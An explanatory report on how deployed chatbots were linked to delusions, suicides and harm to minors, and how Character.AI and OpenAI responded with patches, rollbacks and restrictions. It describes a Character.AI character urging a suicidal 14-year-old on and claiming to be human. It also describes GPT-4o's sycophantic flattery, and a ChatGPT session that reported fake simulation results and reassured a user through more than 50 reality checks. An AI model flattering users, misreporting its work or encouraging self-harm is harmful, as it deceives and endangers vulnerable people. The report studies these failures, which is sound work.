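# Harms from deployed AI chatbots that led to patches instead of withdrawal

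## How a chatbot already in use can be corrected

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers written or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. It had 500 million weekly users by the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Other services, such as Character.AI, offer companion chatbots, which act as a friend, partner or fictional character. People ask both kinds practical questions, and many also tell them about their private troubles.

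Between 2023 and 2026, families, journalists and researchers linked widely used chatbots to delusions, suicides and harm to minors. How far the chatbots caused these harms is still disputed. The companies mostly kept their chatbots in service while they retrained models and added filters, parental controls and age limits. They seldom removed anything. The two large exceptions were Character.AI, which closed open-ended chat to minors, and OpenAI, which retired GPT-4o, one of its most popular models, from ChatGPT. The parts that make up a chatbot service determine how a company can respond and how soon it learns that it needs to.

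### The layers of the service

A chatbot is built on a trained model, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that turns a text into a likely continuation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains models for ChatGPT. It starts with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. The model then writes answers to many prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and each round of training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. How much each signal counts affects how the finished model behaves.

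Giving too much weight to what users like can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. Sharma, McCain and colleagues note in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that training on human feedback can encourage sycophancy.

One product name can cover several versions of a model. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after the model's launch in May 2024. Each involved new training aimed at personality and helpfulness. A user who picked "GPT-4o" in two different months may have been talking to models with noticeably different personalities.

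The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the company places before every conversation and that the user normally does not see. The company can edit it, for example to tell the model to be brief or to avoid flattery, without retraining the model.

Classifiers are separate models that run alongside the chatbot and label messages or users, for example as showing suicidal intent or as likely under 18. The company decides what follows from each label, such as a blocked answer, a hotline number, or a stricter setting for the account. One use is safety routing, which passes a sensitive message to a different model that the company thinks will answer it more safely. OpenAI (2025) describes a router that does this in real time for the parts of a conversation that show signs of acute distress.

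Users reach all this through an app, which also holds their accounts, the menu of models, the parental controls and the memory of past chats. OpenAI found that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Other firms reach the same models through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to a model and receive an answer. They write their own system prompts and build their own apps, so a fix made in ChatGPT's app doesn't reach their customers. A model can also be withdrawn from the API and from ChatGPT at different times. When OpenAI announced in November 2025 that it would drop one version of GPT-4o from the API, a spokesperson told VentureBeat that the date applied only to the API and that GPT-4o had no scheduled end in ChatGPT. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT but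 is keeping two dated versions available to API customers until January 14, 2027. These differences are one reason to test whole services, as *EMPATH* (2026) does. This benchmark for emotional-support chatbots examines the system as deployed, including the software around the model.

These corrections all depend on the developer still controlling access to the model. Once a company has published a model's weights for anyone to download, it can no longer enforce most corrections.

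### From a warning to withdrawal

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) was an early attempt to list the options. It focuses on catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, and proposes responses ranging from blocking individual users, through rate limits, output filters and bans on certain uses, to full shutdown. Many of these also apply to more ordinary harms. The table lists the responses that matter for consumer chatbots, from mildest to most severe. A warning is strictly a kind of patch, since a patch is any change that leaves the product in service, but it has its own row because it requires so little of the company. The speeds in the table are approximate.

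| Response | Layer | Speed | Main cost | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, such as a reminder to take a break | App | Days | Very small; users can ignore it | Yes, at once |
| Patch: new system prompt or classifier | System prompt, classifiers | Hours for a prompt, longer for a classifier | False alarms, stiffer answers | Yes, at once |
| Patch: retraining | Model weights | Weeks or months | Expert labor, new side effects | Yes, by a rollback |
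| Restriction: closing a product or feature to some users | App and accounts | Days to months | Lost access for the excluded group and for people whom the company wrongly places in it | Yes |
| Rollback: an earlier version replaces a newer one | Model version | About a day | Whatever the newer version did better | Yes |
| Withdrawal: the end of service for all users | App, API or both | Hours in an emergency, months for a planned retirement | Broken products, lost customers, distress among attached users | Yes, if the developer keeps the weights |

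One well-documented episode shows how quickly a company can edit a prompt or roll back an update. On a Sunday in April 2025, OpenAI decided that an update to GPT-4o was too sycophantic. It changed the system prompt late that night and began a rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Retraining takes longer because it requires more preparation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) lists the steps: define the harm, find a way to measure it, check the definitions with outside experts, retrain the model or change the product, then measure again.

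Rolling back a chatbot is an easy fix only if an earlier version doesn't have the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues say that market removal can include older versions when nobody knows whether going back to them would solve the problem.

Restricting a feature to certain users is difficult because the company must know who its users are. To keep minors out, it must ask users their age, check it, or guess it from their behavior, and every method lets some children through and locks some adults out.

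Withdrawal is the most disruptive correction, and it becomes more disruptive as the product succeeds. O'Brien and colleagues point to two models that their makers pulled quickly. Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it made things up. Neither had been around long enough for many other products to depend on it. They worried that companies would become less willing to pull a model once customers had built on it, since a shutdown would break those customers' software and send them to competitors, and a cautious firm may lose ground to a careless one. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also lists the loss to users who value a particular model's character among the downsides of retiring it in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025).

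Companies still regularly retire models for reasons unrelated to harm. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in line with their number, and it gives the same grounds for a January 2026 retirement in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises API customers at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialized variants and perhaps two weeks for previews, with a faster timetable if safety requires it. A model's retirement is therefore weak evidence that its maker judged it dangerous, and the stated reason and length of notice are more informative. A withdrawal may also be technically reversible, since Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists.

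### Harms that are hard to see

A developer can choose among these responses only after it knows that something is wrong. Some failures are obvious, such as a chatbot that insults users on its first day. Others have one or more of three properties that make them hard to notice.

Some harms build slowly over many conversations. A man might ask a chatbot every evening whether his colleagues are slighting him, and each answer might be kind and reasonable enough that a reviewer would see no failure in it. After two months, he could have stopped speaking to his colleagues and come to believe that they are working together against him. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes a similar path in mental-health conversations, where prolonged comfort and empathy gradually create a dependence that puts users at risk. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*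 (2026) that signs of danger can be spread across separate chats, each of which looks harmless without the others.

A diffuse harm falls on a small share of users. Suppose an update is fine for nearly everyone but bad for people at the start of a manic episode, who make up one in 20,000 users. A service with 100 million users would expose 5,000 of these people to the update. A trial with 1,000 users would most likely include none of them, so the average satisfaction score would not reflect the harm.

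A contested harm is one whose cause is in dispute. For example, a woman with a long history of depression might talk to a chatbot for weeks and then stop her treatment. Her family might blame the chatbot, while the company points to her history and to several replies that urged her to see her doctor. Both accounts may be accurate, and nobody can observe what she would have done without the chatbot.

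### How developers learn of a failure

In May 2025, OpenAI described how it tests a model before release. Automated tests measured skills such as math and coding, as well as chat performance and personality. Experienced staff talked to the new model to form a general impression of it. Safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, although the company also tested answers about suicide and health. For the most advanced models, people inside and outside the company deliberately tried to provoke dangerous behavior (red teaming). The routine had no specific test for sycophancy at the time. It is also much better suited to users who want to do harm than to users who are gradually being harmed.

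Most published tests have a similar gap, largely because their conversations are too short. Tests with more than one exchange commonly run three to ten turns, according to *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), whereas one reported case in Belgium involved six weeks of sustained use. *K-Bench* (2026) adds that a model may recognize a single explicit statement of crisis but still handle a realistic conversation badly, because people often express distress indirectly and their distress changes as they talk.

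Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions*, measured how concerning chatbot behavior changes as a conversation continues. One AI model played users with five psychological vulnerabilities, including psychosis, mania and depression, and tried to draw unsafe replies from nine chatbots. Another model scored the replies. Across 810 conversations, concerning behavior rose with each turn, most steeply for the simulated users with mania and psychosis. Because the simulated users were trying to provoke failures, the scores don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The conversations also stopped at ten turns, so each covered only a single sitting. The clinicians who checked a sample of the scores agreed with one another only moderately (a correlation of 0.41), so some of the disagreement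 over what counts as harm arises even when experts rate a single reply.

After testing a new version, a company may run an A/B test, in which it gives that version to a small share of users and compares their behavior with everyone else's. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and patterns of use. These measures work well for faults that annoy people, but they can make a more sycophantic version look better.

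Sharma and colleagues, a team from Anthropic and two other institutions, studied more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated. Conversations received thumbs up more often than average when they had a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, or when the user appeared to have already adopted a false belief. The ratings covered whole conversations and came only from people who chose to give them, so they cannot show that users prefer a distorting answer to a sound one. But they do suggest that people often like conversations that are gradually harming them, and that a company relying on thumbs down to detect such harm would be slow to notice it.

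Companies can also monitor live conversations without waiting for a complaint. Classifiers do most of this monitoring. Two measures of their performance are precision, the share of flagged cases that are dangerous, and recall, the share of dangerous cases that they flag. Raising one usually lowers the other, and this tradeoff is severe for rare events. OpenAI compares the problem to medical testing for rare diseases.

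Suppose, hypothetically, that a classifier checks a million users, of whom 100 are in danger. It finds 90 of them, a recall of 90%, but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, or nearly 10,000 people. Its precision, the share of flagged users who are actually in danger, is therefore below 1%. A company can show everyone flagged a hotline number without much harm, but it could hardly close all their accounts. Poor precision thus pushes even a developer that takes the danger seriously toward milder measures.

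Monitoring can also miss harm that develops over time. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude conversations and found severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000, but their method treated each conversation in isolation and could not follow a person from week to week. A classifier that reads one message at a time will miss harm that emerges only across several messages, however high its recall on explicit ones. To address this problem, OpenAI has a model write short notes on earlier signs of danger and supplies them in later chats, an approach it described in May 2026. The notes last for a limited time and so far cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, which excludes delusions that put nobody in danger.

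Complaints from people outside the company can lead to a quick correction when many users notice the same fault. VentureBeat (2025) reported that widespread accounts of flattery came before the April 2025 rollback. Complaints are a poor safeguard when users do not know that anything is wrong. In the Claude data, most users who had acted on a false belief validated by the chatbot continued to believe it and expressed no regret. A relative, doctor or friend then has to raise the alarm, and may never have seen the conversations.

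Press reports and lawsuits are the channels best suited to revealing harm that develops slowly, because journalists and lawyers can sometimes get the whole record of a user's conversations over weeks or months and read it in order. These channels are also the slowest, usually alerting the developer only after someone has been hurt, and they cover the gravest cases, often from one side's perspective. They can show a developer that a kind of failure exists, but not how many other users it has affected.

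## Character.AI and the first cases involving minors, 2023 to mid-2025

In October 2024, a lawsuit made public parts of a 14-year-old boy's conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had been engineers at Google, where they worked on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. This background comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), an order by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida that assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. According to those allegations, Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two men left that November to form Character Technologies.

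Character.AI opened its service on the web in September 2022 and launched a mobile app in 2023. By November 2024, people had downloaded the app more than 10 million times. It was popular with teenagers, and its minimum age was 13 in most places and 16 in Europe, according to *Character.ai can now tell parents which bots their kid is talking to*. The basic version was free, and a subscription with faster replies cost $9.99 a month.

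### How user-made characters work

Users can talk to existing characters or make and publish their own, as Internet Matters' *What is Character AI?* explains. To make a pirate captain, for example, a user enters a name, a short description and an opening line. A longer field, called the definition, usually holds sample dialogue. The user then chooses whether the character is available to everyone, only to people with a link, or only to the user.

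A character's creator writes only the opening line of a conversation. The company's model generates the rest, using the creator's text as added context, much as ChatGPT's model uses a system prompt. Creators can see how many people have talked to their character but cannot read the conversations, so they cannot tell if it is behaving badly.

Users who create characters have limited control over how those characters behave. In tests for the complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2024), a character instructed never to kiss anyone kissed the tester after a few exchanges. Another, instructed not to curse, listed curse words when asked. The plaintiff's side chose these tests and ran only a few, but the results are consistent with how language models work, since instructions make some replies more likely without guaranteeing them. Deleting a bad character therefore doesn't fix the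 underlying fault, and a dependable fix has to come from the company.

On August 2, 2024, shortly before the lawsuit, Character.AI announced that Google would receive a non-exclusive license to its language model technology and that its founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, would return to Google, as Cai (2024) reported in *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal*. According to the lawsuit, the deal was worth $2.7 billion, while a source cited by The Edge Malaysia (2024) said investors would sell their shares at a price that valued the company at $2.5 billion. Most of the staff stayed, and the general counsel, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive, according to The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI*. The company said in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor that it would keep investing in post-training, the later stage that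 shapes a model's behavior, and might use other firms' models as well as its own. It could therefore still retrain its chatbots, but it had lost its founders and part of its research team.

### The death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, who lived in Florida, began using Character.AI on April 14, 2023, two weeks after he turned 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* that his mental health declined soon afterward. By early summer he was spending more time alone in his bedroom and had quit the school basketball team. His parents found him a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December. The therapist, who did not know about Character.AI, diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder and recommended less social media.

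Sewell talked mostly to characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*, especially one named after Daenerys Targaryen. The excerpts in the complaint include romantic and sexual exchanges. Garcia alleges that Sewell identified himself as a minor and mentioned his age in the chats. Sewell wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character and felt he had fallen in love with it.

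Several excerpts concern suicide. Garcia alleges that after Sewell expressed suicidal thoughts, the Daenerys character repeatedly brought the subject up. It asked whether he had a plan, and when he expressed doubt, it replied that this was no reason not to go ahead. In a gentler exchange, Sewell promised to keep living so that he could try to get back to the character, and it promised not to hurt itself.

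On February 23, 2024, after trouble at school, his parents took his phone away. He found it five days later and told the character that he would come home to it. The character asked him to come as soon as possible and, when he suggested coming right away, urged him to. He died that evening. The final messages do not mention death or self-harm. Their meaning depends on months of earlier conversation, so a classifier that checks each message separately would miss it.

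The logs are direct evidence of what appeared on Sewell's screen, but users could edit a character's replies, and Garcia acknowledges that some of the surviving messages are labeled "edited." She could not tell whether the originals were more or less harmful, and argued that the company should have them. The logs also don't show what caused his death. The sequence of events is consistent with the app making a healthy boy ill, with him turning to the app because he was already becoming ill, or with some of both.

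Character.AI called the case tragic, expressed sympathy for the family and said it took users' safety very seriously, CBS News reported. A Google spokesperson told CBS that Google had not been involved in developing Character.AI and had not yet used the technology it had licensed.

### Suing over the design

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The court stamped the complaint October 22, 2024, a day before the filing date given in Miller and Lennett (2024), *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide*. She filed an amended complaint on November 9, according to her Senate testimony (Garcia, 2025).

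Her main theory was product liability, under which a manufacturer can owe damages for a dangerous defect even if it took reasonable care. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to pass for people. They said "um," appeared to pause and type, spoke in lifelike voices and often insisted that they were human. She also alleged that the app offered minors no way to exclude explicit material and carried an app-store rating of 12 and over until about July 2024.

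This focus on design was partly a response to two likely defenses. US law shields online services from much of the liability for what other people post, and the First Amendment protects speech. Garcia argued that her claims concerned the company's own conduct because its model, not the users who made the characters, had produced the harmful messages.

Her complaint proposed patches and restrictions that would leave the service running. It called for safer designs, including chatbots that do not use the word "I," imitate typing or tell personal anecdotes. It also called for clearer warnings and for limiting explicit material to adults.

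On January 24, 2025, the defendants moved to dismiss the case. They argued that users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's output, that Character.AI was a service and not a product, and that the defendants had no special relationship with Sewell that would create a legal duty to protect him. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

By then the company faced a second suit, from Texas, alleging that a chatbot had hinted to a child that killing their parents would be acceptable, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). Character.AI said at the time that it had built a new model for teenagers to steer them away from sensitive or suggestive content. The alleged danger was to other people, which a safeguard focused on suicide would not necessarily detect.

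### Safeguards from mid-2024 to March 2025

The earliest change came around July 2024, before either lawsuit, when the app's age rating rose to 17 and over. Garcia believes that the company changed its content filters at about the same time. Children soon complained in reviews that they could no longer get in. An age rating can only stop children whose phones enforce it, and it has no effect on the website.

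In August, a tester for Garcia opened an account as a 13-year-old and spent just under an hour with characters that the service recommended. A filter flagged inappropriate replies eight times, but the conversations remained sexual. In one, the character wrote 4,135 words to the tester's 80. The filter acted on individual replies, and neither the repeated warnings nor the declared age ended the conversation.

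On October 23, 2024, Character.AI publicly expressed condolences to Sewell's family and linked to a list of new safety features. One was a pop-up that directed users to a suicide hotline. It appeared when the system detected keywords related to suicide, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. The keyword trigger did not depend on the user's stated age. It could catch explicit statements like those in Sewell's earlier chats, but probably not his last messages about coming home.

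When Futurism reporters told several suicide-themed characters, directly and urgently, that they intended to kill themselves, the pop-up rarely appeared. The reporters found little improvement weeks later. They did not publish a detection rate, but such explicit statements are the easiest for a keyword system to detect.

The company announced its separate model for under-18s on December 12, 2024. Adults kept the existing version, while teenagers received one that was less likely to produce sensitive or romantic replies, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. This was the most substantial change because it altered the chatbots' replies. It could have applied to a user like Sewell, if he gave his real age, as Garcia alleges, but not to a child who claimed to be an adult.

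Common Sense Media is an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families. Its *AI Companions Decoded* found that testers could easily get around both the age gates of companion apps and Character.AI's teen safeguards. A separate assessment by the nonprofit found the safeguards especially weak in voice mode, where teenagers could easily reach explicit role-play, and recommended that nobody under 18 use the service. The teen model also did little about emotional attachment to characters, since a character that avoids all sexual content can still be the one a lonely child most wants to talk to.

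The December changes included a notice after an hour of use and more prominent disclaimers, which reminded users that a character was not a real person and warned them not to rely on characters with titles such as "therapist" for professional advice. Character.AI already had a small disclaimer saying that everything characters said was made up. But in one of Garcia's tests, a character called "Mental Health Helper" told a user who claimed to be 13 that it was a real person. Common Sense Media also found that characters might claim to be real despite the disclaimers.

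The hourly notice was better suited to a harm that builds over time, and the company gave minors less freedom to change it. But a teenager could still dismiss it, and because it was based only on length of use, it appeared in the same way whether the teenager was playing a long game or becoming dependent.

In December 2024, parents still could not see how their children used Character.AI, according to Gülen's *Character.AI makes long-delayed safety updates after tragic allegations* (2024). Tech Edition's *Character AI introduces parental supervision tools for teen safety* (2025) covers the launch of Parental Insights, which the company introduced on March 25, 2025. This weekly email listed a child's average daily time on the service, favorite characters and time spent with each. It did not include the conversations, as THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid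 Safety Concerns* (2025) explains.

Sewell's parents and therapist might have learned about the app from such a report. But the child had to turn the feature on and supply a parent's email address. Garcia says her son searched for his confiscated phone and once used her computer to open a new account, so he would probably not have turned it on. A parent who received the email would have learned how much time a child spent with a character each day, but not whether they discussed suicide.

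None of these measures verified users' ages. Character.AI continued to offer open-ended chat to minors until November 25, 2025, when its ban took effect, according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner.

### The court's order of May 2025

Judge Anne Conway signed her order on the motion to dismiss on May 20, 2025, and the court filed it the next day. A judge ruling on such a motion decides whether the case could succeed if the plaintiff's factual allegations were true, so Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

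Courts generally do not treat ideas or expressions as products for product liability purposes. But Conway, of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app. Her examples were the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of reporting tools, the imitation of human mannerisms and the inability to exclude indecent content. She followed an earlier Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. The court in that case treated the app as a product because the claim concerned its design and not the information it displayed.

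The distinction between design and words is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a ride-hailing app. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, but when a character says "um" or declares its love, the alleged defect consists of words. The order does not explain how a jury should separate the two.

Conway held that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, comparing it to a beer vendor who had challenged a ban on selling to young men. But she was "not prepared" at this stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared the characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but in her view had not explained what made them alike. She also drew on an opinion in which Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any person makes an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions about content to an AI system.

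Free-speech advocates criticized her caution. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the First Amendment analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also faults the ruling. They have a point about the comparison with games, since the Supreme Court protected games partly because they convey ideas through characters and dialogue, which Character.AI also uses. But Conway did not rule that chatbot output lacks protection, and she left the defendants room to make a fuller argument later.

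Most of the other claims survived too, including negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. Conway found that, on the facts alleged, releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. Google remained in the case as an alleged component supplier and accomplice. She dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia, dismissed Alphabet at Garcia's request, and let the founders renew their objection to the court's jurisdiction after 90 days.

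Character.AI said it cared deeply about users' safety and aimed to provide an "engaging and safe" space, according to a Free Speech Center report published after the ruling. The order did not require the company to change the app. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman expected the order to encourage more lawsuits but warned that such early wins might give plaintiffs false hope. The parties settled in 2026, before a jury could decide whether the app's design was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

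## ChatGPT in spring and summer 2025: one update rolled back, reports of delusions continue

Sewell Setzer's conversations became public nearly eight months after his death, and only because his mother sued. A fault in ChatGPT was much easier to see in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the default model at the time, made the chatbot flatter people so heavily that users complained at once. OpenAI rolled the update back within days. But some users had fallen into delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT before the update, and others did after the rollback.

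### How the update became sycophantic

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. It combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI wrote a week later that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

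An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without any engineer choosing flattery. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and the model can either point out its flaws or praise it. The primary signal gives the frank answer 8 points and the flattering answer 5, while the signal from user ratings gives them 4 and 9. If the ratings count for a tenth of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.6 to 5.4. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6, and training then makes flattery more likely.

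*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose this version. Engineers produced many candidates and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then gave these to some users in A/B tests. A version that employees came to call HH performed best. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The rate at which people returned had become an important measure for the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

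The last check was hands-on testing by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A team member told the reporters that HH had felt off to them because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in exaggerated language.

OpenAI gives a milder account, saying that some expert testers found the model's behavior slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts could both be accurate if that discussion took place outside the formal tests, but in the employees' version the warning was more specific and the decision to ignore it is harder to defend. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, has cautioned that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them, in a passage quoted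 by Santa Clara University.

OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later said that this was the wrong call. The company already had researchers studying emotional reliance and the tendency of models to mirror their users, but had not made their work part of its pre-release checks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

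Some of the resulting answers were funny, as when ChatGPT told a user who had mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. In more worrying answers, the model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows AI closely, told Fortune (2025) that people might make major life decisions based on advice that was only meant to make them feel good.

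### The version that OpenAI restored

The rollback that began on April 28 replaced one version of GPT-4o with an older one, which OpenAI described as having "more balanced behavior." GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model.

Accounts differ on which version OpenAI went back to. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names a version from November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, which OpenAI had released in late March 2025. Their account is more convincing because they interviewed employees and can explain the choice. GG had improved performance in math, science and coding, and OpenAI would have lost those gains by going back further.

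There is good evidence that GG was sycophantic too. After the complaints about HH, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. If GG came immediately before HH, his criticism also covered GG, the version OpenAI was restoring.

OpenAI's later measurements support this. When it launched GPT-5 in August, OpenAI listed reduced sycophancy among the model's improvements. On a fixed set of test messages, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. The comparison shows considerable room for improvement, though the GPT-4o tested may have been a later version than GG.

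One small test favors the rollback. A reporter for CNN (2025) asked the restored version whether she was a god. It offered to explore the question as a metaphor, but said there was no evidence that any human was literally a deity. This is a reasonable answer, and GG may well have been less sycophantic than HH. But the reporter asked a blunt question with an obvious answer at the start of a conversation, so the test could not show how the model would respond to someone whose strange beliefs had developed gradually over several days.

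OpenAI also promised to change its procedures. It would treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, consider an early trial phase for volunteers, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This last change should help users who enjoy flattery at first and then tire of it, but it should do less for people who stay satisfied while they become deluded.

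Adler was not sure that testing alone would have been enough. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he wrote that OpenAI should certainly have had tests for sycophancy, but he asked what they would have shown and whether the restored model was any better.

### Reports of delusions before and after the rollback

OpenAI's leaders got their first warnings in March 2025, a month before HH, when Altman and other executives received many emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the messages to several colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this put the behavior "on our radar."

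That same month, a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, that her son had suffered a "delusional breakdown." She said ChatGPT had told him to stop taking his medication and to stop listening to his parents. According to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, the FTC received seven complaints alleging that chatbots had caused or worsened delusions or paranoia. The allegations are unverified, but those from March predate the update, so they cannot be about it.

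OpenAI was unlikely to find such cases by itself because its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

Alex Taylor's death shows why it is difficult to blame any one version. Taylor was 35 and had bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder, according to Rolling Stone's reporting, summarized in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). In April he came to believe that he had made contact with a conscious being inside OpenAI's software, and later that the company had killed it. On April 25, the day OpenAI finished releasing HH, he told ChatGPT that he planned violence. Its first replies appeared to encourage his anger, but its safety filters then took effect and it urged him to seek help. Police shot him dead that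 day after he reportedly charged at them with a knife.

He already had a serious illness, and his beliefs had probably formed, at least in part, before HH reached him. OpenAI told Rolling Stone that the stakes were higher for vulnerable people because ChatGPT could feel more personal than earlier technology, and that it was working to reduce the ways the chatbot might unintentionally reinforce harmful behavior.

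From May onward, journalists reported more cases. Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in New York, came to believe he was living in a simulation. ChatGPT told him that the world had been built to contain him but had failed, according to a New York Times article excerpted by Longreads. He had no history of mental illness that might explain the episode, and his belief faded after he asked the chatbot further questions. Another man told CBC News that a chatbot had "insidiously crept" into his mind. He had stopped eating and begun to doubt that the people around him were real.

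By August the press was calling such episodes "AI psychosis," and The Washington Post's *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025) advised readers on how to help those affected. Part of the apparent increase may reflect this attention, since families who had read about one case were more likely to recognize and report another. Growth in ChatGPT's use would also have produced more cases even if each user's risk had stayed the same.

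### Allan Brooks's three weeks

The best-documented case began on May 6, about a week after the rollback. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lived outside Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi after his eight-year-old son showed him a video about it. He had used the chatbot for years for things such as recipes and advice during his divorce, and he had no history of mental illness.

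Brooks later gave his entire conversation history to The New York Times, whose analysis appears in DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. He talked with ChatGPT for about 300 hours over 21 days, writing 90,000 words and receiving more than a million. The article does not specify which version he used, but GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default at the time.

The conversation moved from pi to physics. Brooks said that current methods of modeling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful." Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, said this was when ChatGPT switched from straightforward, accurate answers to flattery. Brooks, who had not finished high school, was skeptical. Around midnight, eight hours after his first question, he asked whether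 he sounded delusional. ChatGPT told him that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world.

Over the following days, Brooks and ChatGPT developed a theory in which numbers could "emerge" over time. ChatGPT named it Chronoarithmics and suggested it might have valuable uses in fields from logistics to cryptography. When Brooks asked for proof, the chatbot ran what it described as simulations and reported that the theory had broken the type of encryption that protects payments worldwide.

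That would have been an emergency if it were true. ChatGPT told Brooks to warn people and drafted messages for him to send to security experts and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency. Only one person replied, a mathematician at a US federal agency who asked for proof. ChatGPT said the others' silence showed how serious the findings were, which turned the lack of replies into further evidence for the story. It later said that at least one security agency was probably watching him.

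The mathematician Terence Tao examined the work for the Times and was not persuaded. He found that it mixed the technical and looser meanings of terms. ChatGPT had written real programs at first, but when these made little progress, it reported successes that had not occurred. Brooks lacked the training to tell the difference, and the long, neatly organized answers looked rigorous.

He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him. This happened partly because a language model uses the earlier conversation as context for its next reply. Toner compared chatbots to improvisational actors, who keep adding to the scene they are in. By the time Brooks asked whether the work was real, the context contained days of text describing it as a historic discovery. Cross-chat memory, which OpenAI introduced that February and turned on by default, could carry some of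 that text into a new chat.

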